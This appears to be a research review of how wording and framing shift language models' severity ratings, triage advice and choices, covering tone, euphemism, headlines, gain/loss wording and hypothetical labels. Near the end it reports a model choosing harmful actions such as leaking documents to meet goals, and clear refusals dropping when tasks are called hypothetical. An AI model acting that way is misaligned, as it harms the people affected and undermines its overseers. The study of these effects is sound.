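| **Neutral tone** | I have type 1 diabetes. I have been very thirsty all day and I feel sick. | The same message, plus "My friend thinks it is nothing serious." |
| **Casual tone** | type 1 diabetic here lol, been super thirsty all day and feeling sick | The same message, plus "my friend thinks it's nothing serious lol" |

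Comparing the two messages in the first column shows the effect of tone alone, and comparing the two in the top row shows the effect of the friend's opinion alone. If the casual tone matters more when the friend's opinion is present, the model may be treating the joke as a sign that the patient agrees with the friend. Another control could add an equally long remark unrelated to the danger, such as "My friend came over this afternoon."

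The ChatGPT Health study varied only the remark, so it has no evidence about tone.

### Colorful, uncertain and chatty patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested changes of tone in medical messages. They used summaries of invented cancer patients, written by GPT-4 and paired with patient questions, as well as real health questions from Reddit. Llama 3 8B, a small model, rewrote these to sound either uncertain or "colorful", meaning expressive and dramatic. Other changes were typographical, such as extra white space. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, then judged whether each patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource.

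These are some of the results for the question about managing at home, as increases over the original messages:

| Change to the message | Changed recommendations | Changes toward less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 points | 6.5 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Extra white space | 6.4 points | 3.6 points |

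Colorful language had the largest effect. But white space produced about half as many changes, and it has no medical meaning, so it is a rough control for the effect of any edit. The paper's margins for changed recommendations are also wide (±4.7 points for colorful language and ±2.8 for white space), and the two ranges overlap. Uncertain language reduced care no more than white space did.

*LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, an MIT News article, describes the study's average effect of 7% to 9% as an increase in advice to self-manage. In the paper, that figure is the increase in recommendations that changed in either direction, and the figures for reduced care are lower.

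A colorful message isn't necessarily casual or minimizing. In a follow-up study that used the same two styles, the instructions for the colorful version were to use exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really" and "very". "I'm really, very tired" arguably describes a worse symptom than "I'm tired", so some change in the advice could be reasonable, though a change toward less care would be odd.

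Everyday wording had no consistent effect in a cleaner test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who used patient-style rewrites and newer models. When the models answered with a letter, they under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 48 answers with the original wording and 10 of 48 with the rewrites, while their accuracy on all 60 vignettes rose slightly. The instructions also differed, because only the original format asked for an explanation. When the models answered in free text, they under-triaged emergencies 35% of the time with the original wording and 50% with the rewrites, but these rates depend on how GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 converted the advice to letters.

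Among these medical studies, only the two by Gourabathina's team and this comparison by Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide evidence on the effect of tone by itself. None of them had patients joke about their symptoms or play them down in their own words.

### Are people steadier than models?

In a follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) showed texts with the same style changes to models and people. They used 100 original texts from the same two sources, the invented cancer cases and Reddit. The people were 36 medical students. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The students and four models answered the same three questions about care.

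Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes in style affect models more than people. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well a model's or person's answer to the original message predicts their answer to the rewritten one. It is zero if the two answers are unrelated.

Mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, so a perfectly steady rater can score the same as one who changes many answers. Suppose one rater says no to managing at home in 98% of cases and never changes an answer. That rater's mutual information is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms), because there is almost no variation to predict. Another rater who says yes to half of the cases, and changes 28% of the answers after the rewriting, also scores about 0.10.

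The models in the study were much like the first rater. They almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. The students recommended managing at home far more often, so they could change many answers and still score higher than the models.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the students did change their answers. On whether to manage at home, the majority answer among students matched the majority answer among models only 38% of the time for the original cancer cases, but 94% of the time for the colorful versions. Since most of the models already said no to nearly all of these cases, the students must have started saying no much more often. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement mainly to fewer recommendations to manage at home.

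If that is right, colorful language made people more cautious, the opposite of its effect on models in *The Medium is the Message*. Counting the changed answers in each direction would show whether people or models are steadier. Until then, the study is weak evidence that changes of tone affect people less than they affect models.

### Question wording, purpose and the first complaint

Three studies from 2026 change something other than tone, but they suggest other ways that a patient's phrasing could affect the advice.

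In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive or a negative way, such as "Is X safe for Y?" or "Is X dangerous for Y?" They built 6,614 pairs of questions. Two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion about the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a positive and a negative question (odds ratio for agreement 0.80). The effect is real but small compared with the disagreement between answers to the same question, which was almost 24%. Yun and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between plain and technical language. They measured what the models concluded about a treatment, so a model could answer consistently and still misjudge how urgently a patient needs it.

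**The purpose of the message.** Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, rewrote 653 ambiguous requests for support in five ways. For example, one version presented the concern as something to document, and another brought in an institution's responsibilities. They then labeled how far seven small open models read emotional or psychological problems into the message beyond what it said. The framing changed how often this happened, but the paper contradicts itself on the most important case, describing documentation framing as producing both the highest rates and lower ones. The study also excluded explicit crisis language and had no casual or minimizing version, so it can't show whether models miss a crisis when the user jokes about it.

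A minimizing description could do more harm at the start of a conversation than later. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge urgency at five points in conversations between a nurse and a patient. On a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the full written record. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and having more of the conversation didn't reliably help.

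The models' scores depended largely on the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. Removing those turns affected scores at every later point, while removing later turns made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they had apparently detected the information but not used it. On 50 of the conversations, three expert clinicians and the models could each decide when they had enough information. The clinicians usually waited longer and scored at least 0.887, compared with 0.295 for the best model.

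Srirag and colleagues didn't vary the tone of the opening. But if a patient starts with "it's probably nothing, just a bit thirsty" and mentions diabetes and vomiting several turns later, a model that relies on the opening may never raise its estimate enough. Testing this would only require rewording the first four turns and leaving the rest unchanged.

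## Do euphemism, alarming language and gain or loss wording change the estimate?

In a single study, published in November 2026, alarming headlines raised language models' ratings of how severe an event was, and positive headlines lowered them. Most other experiments on emotive wording, and on describing outcomes as gains or losses, measured which option a model chose or what it advised. Choices and advice depend on the model's attitude to risk as well as its estimate of the harm. Almost all research on euphemism and severity has tested people rather than models.

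### How euphemism affects people

A company might call a bribe a "facilitation payment". In *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025), Stanley and Neck tested such labels in experiments on bribery and fraud, with 3,081 participants in total. People judged the wrongdoing less severe when it had a euphemistic label, and so were less inclined to punish the wrongdoer.

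Stanley and Neck propose that a euphemism gives people a milder picture of what happened and who was involved, which makes the act seem less severe and weakens their wish to punish it. To check whether some participants had simply misunderstood the euphemism, the researchers had people translate it back into the plain term. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

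These ratings measure the severity of a moral offense, which combines harm with blame. A softer word for bribery might make people think the bribe did less damage, or that the person who paid it was less wicked. Only the first would change their estimate of harm.

*Controlling the narrative* reports a similar result for actions such as torture, which people judged more favorably when it was called "enhanced interrogation". Describing the action in detail reduced the label's effect but again didn't remove it. Participants also considered both labels largely truthful, so checking a text for false statements wouldn't catch this kind of softening.

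*Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* reports an experiment with six scenarios about corporate responsibility, in which people found unethical practices more acceptable and judged ethical actions more favorably when the wording was euphemistic. A test for models should include harmless events too, because a model that rates everything more favorably under euphemism may be reacting to pleasant words in general rather than missing a hidden harm.

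### Has anyone tested euphemism on models?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether euphemism lowers a language model's severity ratings. The closest experiment, in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), replaced euphemisms such as "low-income" with literal terms and compared the scores from RoBERTa, a much smaller and older kind of language model that sorts text into categories. The literal versions scored noticeably higher for negative sentiment and offensiveness.

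RoBERTa is working as intended here, because the literal versions do sound more negative and a sentiment classifier is supposed to measure that. A severity rating should reflect what happened, regardless of how the text sounds.

A direct test could give each event a plain or euphemistic label, with and without a full list of the facts. If euphemism lowered the rating even with the facts present, the model would be making the same mistake as the people in *Controlling the narrative*. Asking for separate ratings of harm and blame would show which rating had changed.

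### Alarming and positive headlines

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested Chinese news headlines about 30 real events and 30 invented ones. They wrote five headlines for each event. Here is what the five might look like for the chlorine accident (these examples are invented):

| Type of headline | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Chlorine leak at pool puts three workers in hospital |
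| Negative verb | Chlorine leak fells three pool workers |
| Emotional, with an approximate number | Pool horror: toxic gas puts several workers in hospital |
| Positive | Three pool workers recover fully after chlorine leak |
| Passive | Three workers hospitalized by chlorine leak at pool |

Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. Each model answered each question five times. Zhou and Zhang also collected 29 pairs of published headlines, each with an objective version and a manipulative one. The table shows how far the severity ratings moved from the objective version:

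| Model | Emotional | Positive | Published manipulative headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | +0.19 |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.54 |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.39 |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.32 |

All four models' ratings moved in the expected directions, and the results were similar for real and invented events. The emotional headlines that the researchers wrote raised severity by an average of 0.75 points, about twice the 0.36 points for published manipulative headlines, so the first figure may overstate the effect of ordinary news. But strong framing was fairly common in the 63,926 headlines that Zhou and Zhang coded from three outlets. Depending on the outlet, 6.8% to 17.2% of headlines used suspense, threats or several manipulative techniques at once. The share was highest for health news, at 25.2%.

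The models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the objective ones. They apparently detected a problem with the emotional headlines but did not fully correct for it when rating the events.

### What the full article changes

Giving the models the article along with the headline reduced the severity bias by 54% for MiMo, 64% for LongCat, 75% for DeepSeek and 80% for Dots. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines, shifts of about 0.2 to 0.35 points remained.

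This is probably because a headline leaves out most of the facts, so a model that reads only "Pool horror" has to guess how badly the gas hurt the workers. Much of the original shift may have been a reasonable inference, as with a joking message that omits the outcome. The shift that remained when the model also had the article is harder to defend. But the article also surrounds one emotional line with a lot of calmer text. Zhou and Zhang didn't test an equally long, irrelevant text, so they can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of diluting the emotional line.

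Supplying the article is still an easy and sensible remedy for a system that sorts news. It is less useful for a chatbot, because a user who describes an accident in one alarming sentence usually hasn't attached a report, so the chatbot would have to ask for the details.

### Weaknesses of the headline study

The emotional headlines also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, so they changed at least two things at once. If "three workers" becomes "several workers", a higher rating may partly reflect a higher guess at the number. Positive headlines have a similar problem. In the invented example, the positive version mentions the recovery but leaves out the hospital. These are emphasis frames, and some probably don't contain the same facts as the objective version.

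Zhou and Zhang also give no confidence intervals that account for the 60 events, and they acknowledge that such an analysis could widen the range of effects. The effect went in the same direction in all four models, which is reassuring, but the models rated the same headlines, so a few unusually dramatic ones could have raised every model's average. The study also had no paraphrase or meaning-change control, so a model that ignored the number of casualties could have produced the same table.

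Zhou and Zhang's study can't show whether alarming language affects models' severity ratings more than people's, because they report no human severity ratings for the emotional or positive headlines. Twenty people rated the objective and negative-verb headlines for the real events, and they rated the negative-verb versions 0.76 points higher. Zhou and Zhang plot that difference with the ratings of how misleading the headlines were, which shifted by 0.33 to 1.06 points for the models.

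### Emotions and loaded terms

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion to text more cleanly, but they measured acceptability rather than severity. They had GPT-5.1 add one positive and one negative emotion to each of a set of short first-person statements from a forum about moral conflicts. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet." Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

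| Rater | Shift with a positive emotion | Shift with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The results for the small models support Saim and Jiang's conclusion that models have a systematic bias that people don't share, but the average shifts of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were no larger than the human ones. The human figures are also uncertain, because one of the four people rated the actions 0.26 points lower with a negative emotion and another rated them 0.85 points higher. Each person saw all three versions of a statement, so they may have noticed what had changed and tried to be consistent, while the models rated each version separately.

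An emotion can also be a relevant fact. Remorse made the models more lenient on average, and many people would agree that someone who regrets an action deserves a milder judgment. But remorse is weak evidence of how much harm the action did. If someone reports feeling terror when a machine caught fire, the terror may be evidence of the fire's size.

Strongly emotional wording seems to matter less on tasks with a correct answer. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that as the emotional wording went from slight to extreme, accuracy on medical exam questions changed only modestly and in no consistent direction. An exam question usually supplies the relevant facts and a fixed set of answers, so it leaves less room for tone to affect the answer than a question like "how serious is this?"

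Loaded terms in a question have a more consistent effect on opinions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), terms favoring one side of a political topic moved the answers of all ten tested models toward that side. The result held whichever of three models scored the answers. This suggests that models tend to follow a user's vocabulary, but a model can adopt a user's term for an event without changing its estimate of how many people the event hurt.

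### Three kinds of framing in FRAGILE

FRAGILE is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that measures choices. For *Framing Matters*, the researchers collected 24,070 decisions with two options each. They cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's obligations. The researchers recorded which option a model chose, then reworded the problem to favor the other one. They did this in three ways:

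- **Value-tinted narration** retells the scenario to bring out a value that supports the other option, such as security or independence.
- **Temporal slice** describes the other option's effects as immediate and the chosen option's effects as distant.
- **Narrative vividness** turns the other option into an action scene, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

As a baseline, they also paraphrased the same problems without any intended framing. The table shows how often each model changed its choice, with the paraphrase baseline in brackets:

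| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The paper's main figure is an average flip rate of 28.6%. That matches the average for Llama, while Mistral's was 21.9% and Qwen's 32.3%. Since ordinary paraphrases changed about a fifth of Llama's choices, most of the flips in the 28.6% figure would probably have happened without any framing. The researchers also always reworded a problem against the model's first choice, so the rates are higher than randomly chosen rewordings would produce.

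Vivid wording changed no more choices than paraphrasing did, but more of its flips came with a large change in the model's answer probabilities. For Qwen, such flips made up 13.2% of all cases under vivid wording and 10.1% under paraphrase. The result contrasts with the headline study, so making an option more vivid may matter less than using words that imply a bigger disaster.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same order, with value-tinted wording having the strongest effect and vivid wording the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B, however, changed its choices in about 86% of cases under all three kinds of framing. A model that tossed a coin would change only half of its choices, so a problem with the set-up seems more likely than extreme sensitivity to wording.

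### Does value-tinted wording keep the facts?

The strongest effect in FRAGILE comes from the rewording that is most likely to change the facts. In one example from *Framing Matters*, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate" in a version that emphasizes independence. The paper describes the facts as the same, but only the first version says the ideology is harmful. A model that becomes less willing to censor the post has responded to a real difference between the texts.

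Another example concerns sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster. In the original, the disaster "might extinguish human civilization", and the sacrifice would certainly prevent it. The value-tinted version describes the disaster as certain and the sacrifice as "the one action that will prevent it". That makes the harm more likely and rules out any alternative, so refusing has higher stakes. This rewrite received the maximum score in the quality check.

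The check was lenient about such changes. GPT-4.1 mini scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 for keeping the facts. A rewrite that added or removed one or two minor details scored 3, which was enough to pass. The model was also instructed not to penalize shifts in emphasis. Value-tinted rewrites averaged 4.44, compared with 4.95 for temporal and 4.92 for vivid ones. Three human annotators also scored value-tinted rewrites lowest for keeping the facts, at 4.51.

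Changing the temporal wording can also change the facts. In one example, a plan to meet a community's "immediate needs" becomes a plan to meet its "enduring needs" over time, which is arguably a different plan. The problem is worse in medical triage, where how soon a patient needs help is one of the main facts. Temporal wording changed 79% of Llama's triage choices, 56% of Mistral's and 55% of Qwen's. But if one patient's option mentions effects "right now" and the other's mentions effects months away, choosing the first patient may be sensible.

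FRAGILE therefore gives good evidence that emphasis can change small models' choices, but weaker evidence that wording changes them when the facts stay the same. It doesn't show whether the models' estimates of harm changed, because a model can judge that censoring a post prevents some harm and still give more weight to free speech.

### VALIGN

*Framing Matters* also proposes a remedy called VALIGN, which changes the model's instructions and its activations:

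1. **Add an instruction.** It tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a description and let its core values guide it.
2. **Find a value direction.** The researchers ask the model what values it bases decisions on and record its activations. This gives a direction w, which they add to the model's activations h when it makes a choice.
3. **Find the framing directions.** They record how temporal and vivid wording changes the activations and keep the four main directions of change, v₁ to v₄.
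4. **Remove them.** The model then continues from the altered activations:

h′ = (h + αw) − the part of (h + αw) that lies along v₁ to v₄

Here α sets how strongly to push the model toward its stated values. With VALIGN, the average flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen.

Much of the improvement may come from the instruction. *FRAGILE*, a conference abstract about the benchmark, concludes that telling a model to rely on its values doesn't reliably suppress framing effects. But in the full results, a general instruction of this kind in the system message reduced the flip rate to 20.8% for Llama and 22.0% for Qwen. For Qwen, that reduction is over 90% of VALIGN's total improvement. The same system message barely helped Mistral, and putting the instruction before or after the scenario instead did little for Llama or Mistral.

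Asking the models to be objective or to reason first appeared to raise flip rates to about 50% or more. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because random answers would flip 50% of the time and the reasoning condition allowed only 150 tokens, about a paragraph. The researchers also say these instructions changed how the models answered in general, so the extra flips may not be due to framing.

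Greater consistency didn't always mean better decisions. On triage problems with a known answer, VALIGN slightly improved accuracy. On conflicts between obligations, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the framing, and Mistral's by 19 points under value-tinted wording, but raised Qwen's by up to 16.5 points. If VALIGN removes the activations that represent urgency, a model might also stop reacting to real emergencies, not just to urgent language. Testing this would require changing the facts of a case, for example by having the patient stop breathing.

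### The same probability as a gain or a loss

Gain and loss wordings are easier to match, because a 20% chance of success is the same as an 80% chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested models on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each decision had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, stated either as the chance of success or as the chance of not succeeding. The models recommended the action, advised against it or answered "uncertain", and scored its risk from 1 to 5.

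The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed completely, from yes to no or from no to yes, in only 0.63%. All the other changes involved "uncertain", most often a move from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. A tester who counted only complete reversals would have concluded that the wording had almost no effect on the models' recommendations.

GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases. The other six models ranged from 22% to 33%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%. Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, repeating the same wording changed the answer 7.1% of the time, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it 34.3% of the time.

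The risk scores are closer to an estimate of stakes than the recommendations are. Their average rise of 0.285 points under loss wording hides a clear pattern:

| Probability of success | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.11 |

The models may be reacting to the size of the printed number. The loss wording describes a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of failure, which looks large, but an 80% chance of success as only a 20% chance of failure.

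The score is ambiguous, though, because the paper defines it as how risky the action "is presented to be". Describing an action in terms of failure presents it as riskier, so a model could raise its score without believing that the danger had grown. Some evidence suggests that more than the score changed. Three people who didn't know which wording the model had seen read 140 pairs of responses and rated the risk in them at 3.24 out of 5 after gain wording and 3.51 after loss wording.

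### Stating both probabilities

A simple remedy almost removed the effect. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that each one stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in a standard form. They tested this on 32 of the scenarios with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Prompt | Changed recommendations | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
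| Instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The 6.7% is about the same as the variation between repeated answers to an identical prompt. The remedy is close to Tversky and Kahneman's procedure of converting every description into one standard form. It removes the difference between the prompts, so it doesn't make the model less sensitive to a one-sided description. That may not matter for a practical system, as long as something reliably rewrites the prompts.

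The remedy suits probabilities because the missing figure can always be calculated. If the chance of success is 60%, the chance of not succeeding is 40%. No similar calculation can recover the plain version of "an unplanned release", because the euphemism may have left out what escaped and how much. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and the researchers didn't check whether the standardized prompts led to better advice.

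### Letting models look up more information

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* examines a different remedy, letting the model read more before it decides. Its four scenarios resemble the disease problem. In each, 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest are at risk, and the model chooses between saving a third for certain and gambling on saving everything. Seven information cards covered subjects such as cost, reliability and the worst case, and the model could open at most zero, two, three or four of them before choosing.

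The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Two cards narrowed the gap in every model, but more cards didn't always narrow it further. GPT-4o mini was slightly more sensitive with four cards than with none.

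Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, which makes the result harder to interpret. The models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so any new reason to avoid gambling mainly raised the number of safe choices under loss wording. That would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also described outcomes both as savings and as losses, which may have had a similar effect to stating both probabilities. Telling these explanations apart would require cards that favor the two options equally.

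For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. Without it, GPT-4.1's gap was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. The models may have recognized a famous textbook problem, or reacted to the mention of deaths, which the gain version leaves unstated. Either way, a test that used only this scenario would misrepresent how these two models handle gains and losses.

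None of the six models reasoned before answering. The paper cites a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording in risky choices. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, changed 33% of its recommendations in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, so reasoning models can still be sensitive to wording when they give advice. Letting a model answer "uncertain" can reveal a small shift that a choice between two options would hide.

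The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students. In decisions where students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. There was no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and they always saw the outbreak and money scenarios first, worded as gains, and then the equipment and forest scenarios, worded as losses. By then they were opening fewer cards, perhaps because they were tired. The 19-point gap could therefore come from the topics or the order as well as the wording, so it isn't a fair benchmark for the models' much larger gaps.

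## Does calling a case hypothetical or fictional change the estimate?

Presenting a case as hypothetical or fictional can change what a model chooses and how often it refuses a request. It is still unclear whether this also changes the model's estimate of how bad the harm would be, because experiments so far have measured choices and refusals rather than these estimates.

### Three questions behind one label

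Starting the chlorine account with "Suppose" can affect some judgments about the leak but not others:

- **How bad would the harm be?** This should stay the same, because the label doesn't change the injuries.
- **How likely is it to be real?** This can reasonably fall, though not to zero, because people sometimes describe their own emergencies as hypothetical.
- **What should the model do?** This can change a lot. A real leak calls for urgent advice, a hypothetical one for an explanation, and a scene in a novel for help with the writing.

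A single question about stakes combines how severe the harm would be with how likely the case is to be real. Suppose a model rates the harm 60 out of 100 in both versions, but gives the plain message a 90% chance of being real and the hypothetical one a 10% chance. Multiplying severity by probability gives stakes of 54 and 6. A tester who asked only about stakes would see a large framing effect, even though the model's severity estimate was the same in both versions.

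A fictional story can also have its own rules. In a comic novel, chlorine gas might only turn everyone's hair green. The question therefore has to be about the harm as written, and the text has to include the outcome.

### Real and imagined shocks

People also choose differently when the harm is imaginary. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them another volunteer was about to receive painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, multiplied by up to ten. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

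People who did the real task kept £12.52 on average, while those who only imagined it kept £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted that people would keep less money when the shocks were real.

Calling the task imaginary may explain little of this gap. Participants in the real task could pay part of the money each time, but the readers had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of the readers' answers match what we would see if 24 of them gave up everything and two kept everything.

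FeldmanHall and colleagues also tried three more detailed imaginary versions. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and made the same 20 choices, but with imaginary money and shocks. They kept about as much money as people in the real task (p = 0.91). Fifteen people are too few to show that the amounts were equal, but the amount of detail and the type of question evidently mattered more than whether the money and shocks were real. A test on models should therefore use the same details and question in the hypothetical and neutral versions.

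In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), 192 students each entered a lab with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. Only 16% of the students in the lab did not press it (p = 0.017).

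The students in the lab weren't sure the danger was real either. They said afterwards that they had been 55% certain, on average, that there would be no shock. They gave this figure in the same debriefing that revealed the truth, so hindsight may have raised it. The results were similar without the 12 students who said they had been completely certain.

Neither experiment asked people to compare the severity of real and imaginary shocks. A student might think the shock would be equally painful on paper and in the lab, but be more reluctant to cause it on paper. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral judgment, suggests that the mouse result could be an ordinary response bias. On that view, people weigh the options the same way in both settings but have a different threshold for acting.

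If only the threshold moved, the people most willing to press the button in theory should also be the most willing in practice. The evidence for this is mixed. In the mouse study, students' answers to ten other written dilemmas predicted their choice in the written version but did not detectably predict their choice in the lab. Bostyn and Roets (2019) acknowledged in a reply to critics that the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, 794 people decided whether two volunteers or a third volunteer would receive real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

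People's choices can also depend on how plausible a hypothetical case seems. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* describes earlier research in which people were less willing to break moral rules when a dilemma seemed implausible.

### How a story changed Qwen's choices

Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether a fictional scenario changes the choices of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. To build a scale of harm, they first listed 22 harmful actions and had Qwen choose the worse one in each of the 231 possible pairs. They presented each pair in ten versions, using five wordings of the question with the options in both orders. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn Qwen's choices into a severity score for each action.

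The scores matched the direction of Qwen's choices in 98% of pairs. When Jaipersaud and Creager left some pairs out of the calculation, the scores still predicted Qwen's choices in 96% of those pairs. Qwen therefore ranks harms consistently, but not necessarily correctly or as people would. Some of the questions asked which action would be "worse to perform", so the scale probably combines the amount of harm with how wrong the action is.

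Next, they set harms against goals. In each conflict, Qwen could achieve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential documents to finish a project on time. It could do the harm or refuse and lose the goal. The measure was the margin:

d = model's score for the harmful answer − its score for refusing

P(harmful answer) = σ(d)

The margin is positive when Qwen favors the harm and negative when it favors refusal. The severity scores, together with a similar scale for the importance of the goals, explained 56% of the variation in margins for conflicts left out of the calculation. So the harm scale captures something that affects Qwen's choices, even though it came from separate questions.

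Finally, Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. This line describes how the margins changed:

d with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × d without story

Here is what the line predicts for three conflicts:

| Margin without story | Chance of harmful answer | Margin with story | Chance of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.9 | 28% |
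| 2 | 88% | −5.3 | 0.5% |

Qwen becomes more inclined to refuse in all three conflicts. The margins fall by similar amounts, between 6.5 and 7.3, and the conflicts stay in the same order. The changes in probability look uneven only because σ is nearly flat at the extremes, where the same shift in margin changes the probability less.

The real margins didn't all fall on the line. The rank correlation between margins with and without a story was 0.69. If both sets of margins are roughly bell-shaped, that means about three-quarters of pairs of conflicts kept their order. Some of the swaps in the other pairs may come from details of the individual stories.

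A general shift toward refusal could mean that every harm seemed worse to Qwen in a story, that every goal seemed less important, or that Qwen became more cautious without changing either estimate. Jaipersaud and Creager didn't rebuild the harm scale inside the stories, so their results can't separate these explanations.

Adding a story also changed the question from which outcome Qwen would prefer to what it would do next, and the instructions for the story version told it to respect "the situation and the available actions". These differences may account for part of the shift. The instructions also didn't mention that the stories were invented, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a story, not of calling a case fictional.

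The answer format also had a large effect. Given the same stories, Qwen's average chance of making a harmful choice was 37.5% when it picked from two labels. It chose harm in 47.8% of answers when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to use a software tool. If the story had simply made the harms seem worse, that effect probably would not depend so much on how Qwen answered.

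### Refusals under a hypothetical label

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the label more directly in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, 2,587 tasks, each presented once as real and once as hypothetical.

| Response | Real | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Soft refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
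| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

Clear refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points, but compliance hardly changed. On balance, ambiguous answers replaced the lost refusals. The drop in refusals alone therefore doesn't show that the model had become more willing to help with harmful tasks.

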